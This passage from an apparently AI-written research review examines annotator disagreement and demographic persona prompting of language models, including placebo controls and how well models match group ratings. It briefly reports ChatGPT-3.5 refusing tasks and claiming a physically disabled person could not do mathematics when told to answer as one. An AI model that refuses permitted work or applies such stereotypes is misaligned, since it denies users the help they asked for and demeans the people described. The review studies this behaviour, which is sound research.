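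After quality checks, 496 pairs remained. The judgments on most pairs had a single peak, but on about 20% a second curve carried substantial weight. The extra curves generally also fitted ten judgments per pair that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had held back, so the splits were not just noise in one set of answers. In one case, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

In a separate experiment, giving raters more context increased their disagreement. The variance of their answers was 0.34 when they saw only a pair of words, 0.41 when they saw sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that paragraphs are more tiring to read, but tiredness should scatter answers, and answers clustered around two points more for sentences and paragraphs than for single words. Without rater demographics, we cannot tell whether the people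 on either side of a split differed in age or education, or just happened to read a verb differently.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each pair and treated such disagreement as a property of the population. Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, used 1,514 of these pairs but assumed nearly the opposite, that every pair has one true label and the votes are imperfect attempts to find it. They reason that whoever wrote the hypothesis had one of the three labels in mind.

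Gruber and colleagues estimated how people vote when each label is the true one. When the true label is contradiction, 66% vote "contradiction" and 31% vote "neutral". When it is neutral, only 7% vote "contradiction". About 30 contradiction votes out of 100 are therefore enough to outweigh 70 neutral ones. In one pair, the premise describes a woman holding a child in a purple shirt, and the hypothesis is that the woman is asleep at home. Of the 100 raters, 53 chose neutral, 46 contradiction and 1 entailment. The pair is neutral by majority vote but a contradiction according to the estimates.

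It seems harsh to call the 53 raters mistaken, since people do fall asleep holding children. The method may well recover what the writer intended, but that isn't necessarily what follows from the premise. Gruber and colleagues had only the vote totals, so they had to assume that all raters were equally skilled and couldn't link votes to individuals or demographic groups. The pairs were also unusually difficult, because Nie and colleagues had selected those on which only three of five earlier labels agreed.

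*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a position paper on inference, attributes much of the variation to the text. It proposes generating a version of an ambiguous pair for each meaning and classifying each version. If ambiguity is the main cause, this should help far more than describing the rater.

Raters can disagree even when only one answer is valid. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports on inference from sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the activity. Typically only one label was correct, but raters disagreed because they had trouble imagining a scenario other than the first that came to mind.

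### What counts as a name?

Named entity annotation means marking names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, place and organisation. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared annotations of the same texts in English, Danish and Bavarian, and classified the cause of each disagreement in a sample.

| Cause | English (200 cases) | Danish (118) | Bavarian (64) |
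|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Different guidelines | 80.0% | 52.5% | 17.2% |
| Rater error | 10.5% | 41.5% | 67.2% |

The English and Danish figures compare successive versions of published datasets, and the labelling rules changed between versions. For example, one Danish version labels ferry routes as places and another labels them as "miscellaneous". The Bavarian figures compare the unreconciled labels of two people who worked independently, which is closer to ordinary annotation. Some of the Bavarian "errors" would have been acceptable under one of the English rulebooks, so whether a disagreement counts as an error or a guideline difference partly depends on the rulebook. Two assessors who classified the same 50 English cases reached a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.62, so the percentages are approximate.

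Peng and colleagues did not analyse rater demographics. The closest they come to an effect of background is local knowledge. Feucht, for instance, is a small town in Bavaria, and a rater who has never heard of it may not recognise it as a name. Where a rater grew up could easily affect that label, but only by making the rater more or less likely to get it right.

Peng and colleagues also surveyed 27 computational linguistics students after a seven-minute introduction, and kept the answers of 14 whose labels mostly matched at least one published version. These students had the same brief training and worked in much the same field, but they still disagreed about whether "God" is a person and whether "William Hill" meant the businessman or the bookmaker he founded.

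### A direct test of gender

In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compared men's and women's labels on four tasks: emotion in headlines, similarity between words, sentiment, and a form of inference in which raters judged how certain a writer was that something was true. To see whether a difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the raters between the two groups and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones. Shuffling raters rather than individual labels made it less likely that a few raters with unusual habits would be mistaken for a gender difference.

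Men's and women's labels differed significantly only for sentiment (p = 0.02), where men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women. For inference, p was 0.76. Men and women did not agree significantly more with their own gender than with the other on any task.

These results are weak evidence for the expected division between subjective and objective tasks, though they appear to fit it. Only three men and three women rated the headlines, and there are just 20 ways to split six people into two groups of three, so the test had little chance of finding a gender difference in the most subjective of the four tasks. For sentiment, Biester and colleagues tested a difference they had already noticed in the charts, which makes a significant result more likely. They warn against generalising from their results to other datasets or to attributes such as race. Men's and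 women's offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN hardly differed either, so the lack of a clear gender difference on inference doesn't set that task apart from subjective ones.

### Models on tasks with right answers

Changing the profile in a prompt does not change the model's training. If the model gives different answers under two profiles to a question with one right answer, at least one of those answers is wrong. Researchers can therefore use such questions to count the errors that a stated identity causes, without human ratings.

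In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested four models from 2023 on 24 datasets covering subjects such as chemistry, law and programming. They told each model to answer as one of 19 kinds of people, such as "a Hispanic person" or "a physically-disabled person", and noted that none of these people had a justifiable reason to score lower. In the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, answering as "a human" made no significant difference, but most of the other profiles reduced accuracy. Answering as a physically disabled person or a religious person reduced it by more than 35% relative to the "human" profile. Answering as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person caused no significant overall drop.

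Refusals made up 58% of the errors under the physically disabled profile. The model wrote that a disabled person could not do mathematics, although it rejected this idea when asked directly. A researcher would notice refusals, but other errors were less visible. On college mathematics questions that the model answered under both profiles, it was 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. In an annotation experiment where the prompt allows only a label, the output would not reveal such an error.

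Gupta and colleagues found a significant drop on at least one dataset for 42% of the profiles with GPT-4-Turbo, 80% with Llama 2 and 100% with the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. Each profile was tested on 24 datasets, so a few significant results would turn up by chance, and the size of the drops is better evidence than these counts. The prompts may also have contributed to the effect, because one of the three versions told the model to mirror the person's "knowledge and abilities", which encourages it to estimate how able that person is. Annotation prompts like those of Schäfer and colleagues don't include such an instruction.

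Instructions to avoid stereotypes or not to refuse barely helped, but adding a relevant profession did help, for example "a physically disabled historian" on history questions. An occupation stated in an annotation profile could therefore offset or strengthen the effect of the other attributes.

### Names, favourite colours and schooling

Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to identity. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which were told a name or a favourite colour and then given 27 tasks with verifiable answers. Neither detail should affect the answer to a mathematics problem, yet accuracy changed significantly on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail. The largest drops were close to 30 percentage points.

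These figures describe the worst of twelve names or six colours on each task, so they overstate the risk from any single name or colour. But a regression across all of them also showed a significant average drop, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Names such as Muhammad, Fatima and Yumi hint at gender and ethnicity, but the colours, which hint at neither, still affected 59% of the tasks in Llama 3.1 70B. A drop in accuracy after adding a demographic profile therefore does not by itself show that the model applied a stereotype.

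For education, by contrast, Luz de Araujo and colleagues think a model should do worse when it plays an uneducated person than when it plays a graduate, and they score models on whether accuracy rises with the stated level. Accuracy rose on 51% to 88% of tasks in the largest Llama and Gemma models, while the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear pattern. On average, each of the five steps from "uneducated" to "graduate level" added 0.7 percentage points to accuracy.

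Gupta and colleagues would presumably object to the same behaviour if the profile stated a race. Yet reading scores in POPQUORN differed by race as well as by education, so a model that faithfully imitated POPQUORN's raters would also answer worse as a Hispanic person than as an Asian person. For a researcher who wants correct labels, both drops in score are errors. A lower score for less schooling could be useful to someone studying how well different readers understand a leaflet, but only if the model made the same mistakes as those readers, which the order of the scores doesn't show.

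The effect persists in recent work, though it is smaller. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) compares 18 demographic profiles with a neutral prompt on 1,055 programming problems. The code was correct for 67.58% of the problems with the neutral prompt and for 66.04% on average with the profiles, or about 16 fewer problems. All 18 profiles did worse than the neutral prompt, by 0.19 to 3.60 percentage points.

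The net losses hide most of the changes. The study also reports odds ratios, which fit its other figures if they compare the problems solved only with the profile and those solved only with the neutral prompt. On that reading, the worst profile lost about 78 problems that the neutral prompt had solved and gained about 40 that it had not. The mildest profile, a senior Spanish man, lost about 57 and gained about 55. The two profiles changed the outcome on almost the same number of problems, 118 and 112, although the first had a much larger net loss. Some of these changes may be random variation that would also appear if the same prompt were run twice.

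### Would the rater take the label back?

One way to test whether a difference between two raters is a mistake is to give each of them any facts or rules they were missing, then ask them privately whether they still stand by their label. This is more practical than relying on whether the task is called "subjective", because raters disagreed about swatting even in inference, which was supposed to have right answers.

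A rater who highlighted the wrong date will usually withdraw the answer once she sees the right sentence in the passage. A rater who mislabelled Feucht because she didn't know it was a town will usually do the same once she is told. Both answers were mistakes, and a demographic profile that makes a model repeat them lowers the quality of the labels, even if people who fit the profile do make such mistakes more often.

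In the example of the sleeping woman, the raters may discover that one of them took "holding a child" to mean that she was awake. If each accepts the other's label under the other's reading, they disagreed about what the text means. Rewriting the text or recording both readings would address this. A rater's demographic profile could help only if people of different backgrounds tend to choose different readings, and none of the inference studies with many labels per pair tested whether they do.

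The retired woman of 72 and the teenage boy may agree on who wrote "relax bro, nobody asked you", to whom and in what tone, and still rate its offensiveness differently without either being mistaken. In this case, giving a model the rater's profile could in principle make its label more accurate, provided that the woman's rating reflects something she shares with others who fit the same description.

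The raters should hear the reasons for the other label but not how many people chose it, because people also give way to a majority. Guidelines need similar care, because a rater may change her label to comply with a rule without changing her mind. Aroyo and Welty suspected that detailed guidelines in general have this effect.

The test applies to individual disagreements, so one task can contain all of these cases. An older rater might call a comment harmless because he doesn't know that a word in it is a slur, then change his rating once someone explains it. Disagreements like this could account for some of the age gap in offensiveness ratings. The POPQUORN data can't show how much, because nobody asked the raters to reconsider their labels.

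## Do models shift more on politeness or on offensiveness when told who is rating?

Schäfer and colleagues found that demographic profiles changed the labels of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more on politeness than on offensiveness. The difference between the tasks was 0.05 or 0.06 points on a five-point scale. There is good reason to be careful with this result, because irrelevant facts in the same study, such as a favourite colour, moved the labels about as far as demographic profiles did, and further on offensiveness.

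### The experiment

Schäfer and colleagues excluded POPQUORN raters who had not disclosed their demographics and used three raters for each text. This gave them 4,500 annotations of 1,500 comments and 11,151 annotations of 3,717 emails, and each annotation supplied one profile.

The placebo prompts kept the profile's sentence but replaced the demographic attributes with height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoys (food, sleep or friends). The values were random, so a height of 210 cm appeared about as often as 170 cm. With two wordings of each kind of prompt, including the unconditioned one, there were roughly 73,000 requests per model, which cost $54 in total for GPT-4o and $60 for Claude.

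They measured a profile's effect as the average size of the change in the label, in scale points:

shift = average of |label with profile − label without profile|

Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic information influences GPT-4o and Claude more when they rate politeness than when they rate offensiveness. GPT-4o's labels shifted by 0.25 points on politeness and 0.19 on offensiveness, and Claude's by 0.21 and 0.16. A shift of 0.20 could mean that one label in five changed by one step.

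### Why tell a model a house number?

*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) compared experiments of this kind to drug trials. Some patients improve after taking any pill, so trials compare patients given the drug with patients given an inert pill. Similarly, adding any sentence to a prompt may change a model's answer, whatever its content. Studies of cultural bias in language models had no equivalent of the inert pill, and the paper proposed one.

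They gave four models nine kinds of facts about an imagined person, each with 30 values and five wordings. Country, name, favourite food and words for relatives are clearly linked to region. Disease, hobby, favourite programming language, favourite planet and house number have little or no link to it, and served as placebos. The questions came from four datasets. Two covered matters that differ between cultures, such as etiquette. The other two covered science exams and everyday moral judgments, which were supposed to have the same answers everywhere. If a model used the facts sensibly, its answers would vary most when a cultural fact accompanied a cultural question, and very little otherwise.

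Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The answers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural facts. Stating that the person came from India changed 7 of Llama's 50 science answers, while stating that the person liked biryani changed 14. Another question asked whether it is acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. When the prompt said the person was learning the programming language Groovy, Llama answered that it was acceptable, because the sentence was grammatical. When the prompt said Java instead, Llama answered that it was not acceptable, because the question was a moral one.

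Some of this variation may have been legitimate, since GPT-4's answers varied most on moral dilemmas that different cultures could well resolve differently. The study also used countries instead of age or race, and three of its four models were weak even by 2024 standards. But its method is easy to apply to annotation, and it changes how the politeness result looks.

### Subtracting the placebo

Schäfer and colleagues published the placebo shifts separately for each colour, zodiac sign and other attribute. Averaging these shifts, weighted by the number of annotations, gives an overall placebo shift for each model and task, which can be subtracted from the shift with demographic profiles. Their paper includes neither the overall placebo shifts nor the subtraction.

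| Model and task | Demographic profile | Placebo | Profile minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 | +0.02 |

Only Claude's politeness labels shifted more with a demographic profile than with a placebo. Rounding could explain the −0.01, but probably not the two figures of −0.05. Placebo shifts for individual colours, each based on about 400 comments, typically differ by about 0.02. Chance variation in an average over all 4,500 annotations should be much smaller.

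Both models still shift more on politeness than on offensiveness after the placebo shifts are subtracted. The difference falls from 0.06 to 0.04 points for GPT-4o and rises from 0.05 to 0.07 for Claude, because the placebos moved GPT-4o's labels slightly more on politeness and Claude's slightly more on offensiveness. The difference between tasks is therefore not simply a result of politeness labels being easier to disturb with any added text.

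But demographic profiles moved politeness labels about as far as placebos did, and moved offensiveness labels less than placebos did. After the subtraction, it is therefore just as accurate to say that the gap reflects offensiveness labels being unusually stable under the profiles as that it reflects politeness labels being unusually sensitive to them.

The placebo prompts were not a perfect control, which may explain some of the negative values. A demographic prompt shares most of its words with the unconditioned prompt about a person of "any gender, any race, any age", while a placebo prompt about a Capricorn in house 1265 shares far fewer. If models' labels change more when the wording changes more, the placebo shifts set the baseline somewhat too high. This would affect both tasks, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

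### Are the demographic effects more systematic?

Schäfer and colleagues found that some placebo shifts were larger than the demographic ones, especially on offensiveness. They argue that demographic effects are still more systematic, because the placebo values all gave similar shifts while certain demographic groups stood out. This is a reasonable test, because if an irrelevant sentence changes the labels only by being there, it should not matter whether the favourite colour is red or green, whereas a model that uses the rater's age might well give different labels for a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old.

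Ages and colours make a fair comparison, since there are ten age groups and eleven colours, with similar numbers of texts in each.

| Model and task | Lowest and highest shift by age | Lowest and highest shift by colour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.16 to 0.22 | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.22 to 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
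| Claude, politeness | 0.16 to 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.21 |

In the first three rows, the shifts vary exactly as much between colours as between ages. But Claude's shift on politeness rises with age, from 0.16 for the youngest raters to 0.17 or 0.18 for those aged 25 to 39, 0.21 or 0.22 from 40 to 64, and 0.26 for people over 65. Such a steady rise over ten groups is hard to attribute to chance. It also explains the one positive value in the subtraction. Claude's average shift was 0.17 for profiles under 40, below the placebo figure, and 0.23 for those 40 and over.

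Age may not be the cause, however. Claude's politeness shift rises almost as steeply with education, from 0.17 for a high school diploma to 0.21 for a college degree and 0.25 for a graduate degree. It also differs by occupation, from 0.16 for students to 0.25 for retired people. These attributes are related, since most students are young and most retired people are old, and Schäfer and colleagues ran no regression on the shifts to separate their effects.

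The evidence for other groups is weaker. GPT-4o's offensiveness labels shifted by 0.29 for non-binary raters, compared with 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women. But the non-binary figure comes from 124 annotations, and GPT-4o showed no such difference on politeness, where there were 333. Claude showed no such difference on offensiveness, and its politeness labels shifted slightly less for non-binary raters.

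Some patterns in the placebo results would also look like findings if they concerned a demographic attribute. Claude's offensiveness labels shifted by about 0.20 for people up to 180 cm tall and by 0.23 for people of 190 cm or more. Both models' offensiveness labels shifted most for the zodiac sign Cancer, by 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Claude. The random draw may have paired that sign with comments that were hard to rate. This is a more likely explanation than the word's other meaning as a disease, since both models seem to have received the same pairings.

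So the argument holds for one model on one task. For the other combinations of model and task, the published averages give little reason to think that the models responded differently to a stated age than to a stated favourite colour.

### What absolute differences hide

The measure ignores direction, as Schäfer and colleagues themselves point out, and this weakness works in their favour. Suppose a comment lies on the border between "slightly" and "moderately offensive", and a model picks each label half the time. Two identical requests without a profile would then give different labels half the time, so the measured shift would be 0.5. Now suppose a profile raises the chance of "moderately offensive" to 80%. The model's average label rises by 0.3 points, but the measured shift stays at 0.5. This is because the label without the profile is still equally likely to be either one, so it differs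 from the label with the profile half the time.

A profile can therefore have a real effect that the subtraction misses. Averaging the signed changes would reveal it, because random changes cancel out and leave the consistent ones.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) report the size and direction of shifts for both POPQUORN rating tasks in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They tested 23 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models and read the probabilities of the five labels directly rather than sampling answers. Each profile below stated one attribute. The figures are average changes for instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow requests), converted here to points on the five-point scale.

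| Profile | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.32 | +0.01 |
| Asian | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Man | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Woman | +0.16 | +0.04 |

Every profile raised the average politeness rating, while some profiles raised the average offensiveness rating and others lowered it. The group named in the profile also made more difference to offensiveness ratings than to politeness ratings. The averages for White and Black profiles were 0.42 points apart on offensiveness and 0.19 on politeness. Those for men's and women's profiles were 0.17 points apart on offensiveness and 0.04 on politeness.

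By this standard, stated identity matters more for offensiveness than for politeness, the opposite of what Schäfer and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because labels can shift from their unconditioned values without differing between groups. If every profile raised every politeness label by half a point, for example, the measured shift would be large, but every group would still get the same labels. GPT-4o and Claude may have behaved this way, or they may differ from the smaller open models. Schäfer and colleagues released their models' predictions, so someone could calculate the signed shifts.

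Absolute shifts in ratings can be misleading. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a profane Reddit comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Without a profile, the label probabilities of Llama 3.1 70B correspond to an average offensiveness rating of 3.5. The average falls to 2.5 with a man's profile and to 1.2 with a woman's. These are shifts of 1.0 and 2.3 points, but the rating falls by at least 1.0 point whichever gender is stated.

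### The same prompt twice

A placebo shows how far an irrelevant sentence moves the labels, but not how much they would vary if the researcher sent the same request again. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of cost, so they didn't measure that variation.

They also used the models' default settings, which allow considerable randomness. The main setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable output. According to Anthropic's documentation, temperature for the Claude models defaults to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and results are not fully deterministic even at 0. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring by models, found that temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated runs, depending on the model.

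A model's ratings can also be more random on some tasks than on others. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports how well models agreed with themselves over three identical runs. On summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were highly consistent when they rated coherence, but not when they rated fluency. On MT-Bench, a test based on chatbot conversations, Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was only 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.27 for Llama 3.1. Ratings of politeness and offensiveness could therefore shift by different amounts even without a stated profile, because the model's ratings are more random on one of the tasks.

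The lack of a comparison between identical requests should have little effect on the gap between the tasks. The profile and placebo labels contain the same kind of randomness and are compared with the same unconditioned labels, so subtracting the placebo figure from the profile figure removes most of it. But without that comparison, it is unclear whether the added text affected the politeness labels at all. If two identical requests produce labels that differ by 0.25 points on average, neither the profiles nor the placebos had a measurable effect on GPT-4o's politeness labels. The placebo text probably did affect the offensiveness labels, because randomness alone should raise the profile and placebo figures equally, and the placebo figure is 0.05 points higher in both models.

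### Whom the models resemble without a profile

Schäfer and colleagues also examined whose ratings the models' labels resembled when the prompt gave no demographics. They measured how far the model's label was from each person's rating of the same text, again ignoring direction, and regressed that distance on the person's demographics.

Race had the clearest effect. On offensiveness, GPT-4o's labels were 0.22 points further from Black raters' labels than from White raters', and Claude's were 0.19 points further. On politeness, the gaps were 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude. The models' labels were also further from older raters' labels on offensiveness, by roughly 0.01 points per year of age, but not on politeness. Gender and occupation made no significant difference.

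The largest apparent gap in the study is by education, on politeness, but it rests on only three or four raters. The models' ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from those of people who had not finished high school than from everyone else's. That reference group contributed 76 of the 11,151 annotations, at about 22 sampled annotations per rater.

The mismatch between the human and model scale labels may explain part of the race gap. It makes groups that more often give high ratings look further from the model, and Black raters gave higher ratings on both tasks.

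The choice of labels can't be the whole explanation, because Occhipinti and colleagues used the human scale's own labels and got a similar result. They compared the distribution of a model's label probabilities with the distribution of each group's ratings. Averaged over politeness, offensiveness and the intimacy of tweets, the instruction-tuned models were about 0.19 scale points further from Black raters than from White ones. Most texts had only a few Black raters, which makes that group's distribution harder to match, but correcting for this did not change the order of the groups. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) also found that GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama aligned better with White people than with Black people on offensiveness ratings from several other datasets. It attributes contradictions between earlier studies to each study's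 reliance on a single dataset.

Even so, demographics explained only 1.2% to 1.6% of the variation in the distance between models and people. Individual raters differed far more. In the regressions, a rater's distance from the model typically differed from the average rater's by 0.23 to 0.32 points, at least as much as the gap between Black and White raters. GPT-4o's labels are slightly closer to White raters' on average but far from those of many individual White raters, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it rates "like a White person".

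### The models beside the human ratings

GPT-4o's and Claude's labels shifted more on politeness, the task where demographics explain less of the variation in people's ratings.

This mismatch suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models shift more on the wrong task. A share of variance and an average shift measure different things, and the age gaps among human raters are, if anything, better established for politeness. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, also found that how strongly an attribute influenced human labels did not predict whether stating it would bring a model's labels closer to the human ones.

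The difference may also be partly due to where the ratings fall on the scale. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) gives POPQUORN's average ratings as 1.88 for offensiveness and 3.31 for politeness. Many comments are therefore near the bottom of the offensiveness scale, where a label has little room to go down, while a typical email's politeness label can move both ways. If the models' labels are distributed similarly, politeness should show larger shifts for that reason alone. But lack of room would also limit the placebo shifts, and Claude's placebo shift was larger on offensiveness than on politeness. The demographic profiles themselves must therefore have contributed to the gap, at least in Claude.

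The most likely candidate is Claude's larger shift for older profiles, the only pattern that clearly exceeded the placebo results. It doesn't match the human age pattern, because Claude's shift keeps growing up to the oldest group, while human politeness ratings jump after 25 and then follow no clear trend. The measure also ignores direction, so the published averages don't show whether an older profile made Claude rate the emails as more or less polite.

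## Does naming a group bring the model closer to that group's ratings?

Naming a group in the prompt does not reliably bring a model's ratings closer to that group's, and on offensiveness it often moves them further away. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues compared nine models' ratings with the average ratings given by men, women, and White, Black and Asian people in POPQUORN. The models ranged from FLAN-T5 (2022) to Qwen 2.5 (2024) and included GPT-4.

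Each model first predicted how "a person" would rate a text from 1 to 5, and then how, for example, "a White person" would rate it. The measure of error was

error = |model's rating − group's average rating|

Sun and colleagues used a regression with an offset for each text to estimate the average change in error for each model and profile. The table shows how many of the nine models had a significantly smaller or larger error with the profile.

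| Profile | Offensiveness: smaller error | Offensiveness: larger error | Politeness: smaller error | Politeness: larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Woman | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| White | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The profiles reduced the error in 25 of 45 cases on offensiveness but in only 7 on politeness, where they increased it in 19. Most of the politeness changes were under 0.05 points, and their direction could vary within one model. GPT-4's politeness ratings moved 0.11 points closer to Asian raters' when the prompt named an Asian person, but 0.13 points further from Black raters' when it named a Black person. On offensiveness, the error fell most consistently for White raters, whose ratings most of the models already matched best.

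At least one of the gains is doubtful. When the prompt named a Black person, GPT-3.5's error for Black raters on offensiveness fell by 0.18 points, but the model gave no valid rating for 71.1% of the comments, compared with 1.3% when the prompt named no group. The improvement was presumably measured only on the comments that the model did rate, which may have been the milder ones. GPT-4 always gave a valid rating, and its error on the same ratings did not change significantly.

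Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested profiles more thoroughly on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They compared 31 profiles, covering every combination of gender, race, age, education and occupation, with a prompt that had no demographic information. They measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

On politeness, four of the five models agreed best with people when the prompt contained no profile. If profiles made no difference, one of the 31 profiles would probably have scored highest by chance, so this is fairly strong evidence that they reduced agreement. Naming the rater's race, for example, lowered Llama 3.2's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, three models did best without a profile. Race was the only attribute that sometimes helped, and stating it alone raised Qwen 2.5's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256.

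### Comparing distributions instead of averages

Groups' ratings typically differ by 0.2 points, which a model that answers with a whole number can't express. An average also doesn't show whether a group's members agreed with one another. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of ratings. They had 23 models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate POPQUORN's comments and emails and the intimacy of Twitter posts.

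The models answered with a letter from A (the lowest label) to E (the highest). Their distributions were the probabilities they gave the five letters. Occhipinti and colleagues left out groups with too few raters, including Hispanic and non-binary people.

They measured the gap between two distributions with the Earth Mover's Distance. If each distribution is a row of five piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work means the share of earth moved times the number of steps it travels. The formula is

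EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

Here P₁ is the share of the first distribution on label A, P₂ is the share on A and B together, and so on. Q₁ to Q₄ are the same shares for the second distribution. The largest possible distance is 4, when one distribution is entirely on A and the other entirely on E. Occhipinti and colleagues converted the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

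similarity = 1 − EMD / 4

Their example is the profane Reddit comment about politicians and women's bodies. Four men and four women rated it:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women's ratings | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men, running share | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Women, running share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

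The men all chose one of two neighbouring labels, while half of the women rated the comment not offensive at all and one rated it very offensive. Comparing averages would miss this difference, because both groups average 2.5 on the five-point scale. The EMD between the two groups' ratings is 1, which gives a similarity of 0.75.

By the same calculation, a man's profile raised Llama 3.1 70B's similarity to the men on this comment from 0.76 to 0.91. A woman's profile raised its similarity to the women slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model put most of its probability on the label that half of them had chosen. But its average rating went from about 1.0 point above the women's average to 1.3 points below, so a profile can bring the model's distribution of ratings closer to a group's while moving its average further away.

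### Opposite results on offensiveness and politeness

Occhipinti and colleagues measured the effect of a profile by subtracting the similarity without the profile from the similarity with it, using the same people's ratings both times. A change of 0.25 corresponds to moving the whole distribution by one label.

Across all groups and tasks, profiles made almost no difference on average to how closely the twelve instruction-tuned models matched the groups' ratings. Five models improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. But the effects differed by task and group. On offensiveness, naming Black raters reduced the models' similarity to them by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one label in the wrong direction. Naming Asian raters or women reduced similarity to the named group by 0.035. A profile that combined "Black" and "woman" reduced similarity to Black women by 0.087,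 the largest loss in the study. On politeness, none of these profiles reduced similarity.

The tasks differ because the models' ratings without a profile were wrong in different ways. On a scale from 0 for the lowest label to 1 for the highest, people rated the emails' politeness at 0.58 on average, while the models without a profile rated it at 0.38. Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which usually brought them closer to people's ratings on politeness. On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models' ratings were not too low to begin with, so raising them usually widened the gap. Across models and profiles, the correlation between the rise in a model's rating and the change in similarity was +0.75 for politeness and −0.93 for offensiveness.

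The next table compares the instruction-tuned models' average shifts with each group's actual deviation from the overall human average. The shifts were given earlier in points on the five-point scale, but the table uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which one point equals 0.25.

| Group | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Politeness: people | Politeness: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
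| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Averaged over the five profiles, the upward shift was almost the same on both tasks, at 0.020 for offensiveness and 0.022 for politeness. The paper's text describes the offensiveness shifts as upward for every group, but the figures include small decreases for White people and men.

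A profile can bring models closer to a group's ratings without capturing how that group differs from other raters. Asian raters scored the emails 0.027 below the overall average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings by 0.029. This still brought the models closer to Asian raters, whose average was about 0.55, because the models' average was only 0.38. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the gain on politeness comes mainly from correcting a general error. Only 5 of the 11 gender and race profiles, including combinations, moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group differed.

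### Exaggerated differences

Comparing a group's deviation with the model's shift is only fair if the model starts at the human average, which it didn't on politeness. Comparing two profiles avoids this problem, because any shift common to both cancels out.

Black and White raters' offensiveness ratings differed by 0.070 on average. The models' ratings with Black and White profiles differed in the same direction, but by 0.106, about 50% more. The models also rated comments 0.043 higher with a woman's profile than with a man's, although women's and men's real ratings were practically the same. On politeness, Black raters gave slightly higher ratings than White raters, but the models gave lower ratings with the Black profile than with the White profile.

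Occhipinti and colleagues attribute these shifts to the models applying stereotypes about which groups take offence more easily, whether or not those stereotypes are true. The offensiveness results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't show where the stereotypes come from.

Exaggeration alone can't explain the large drop in similarity to Black raters, however. If the models had started at the overall human average, they would have been 0.052 below Black raters' average, and a shift of 0.080 would have brought them closer, to 0.028 above it. Similarity fell by almost as much as the ratings rose, which suggests that the models already rated the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did, and that nearly the whole shift took them further from Black raters' average.

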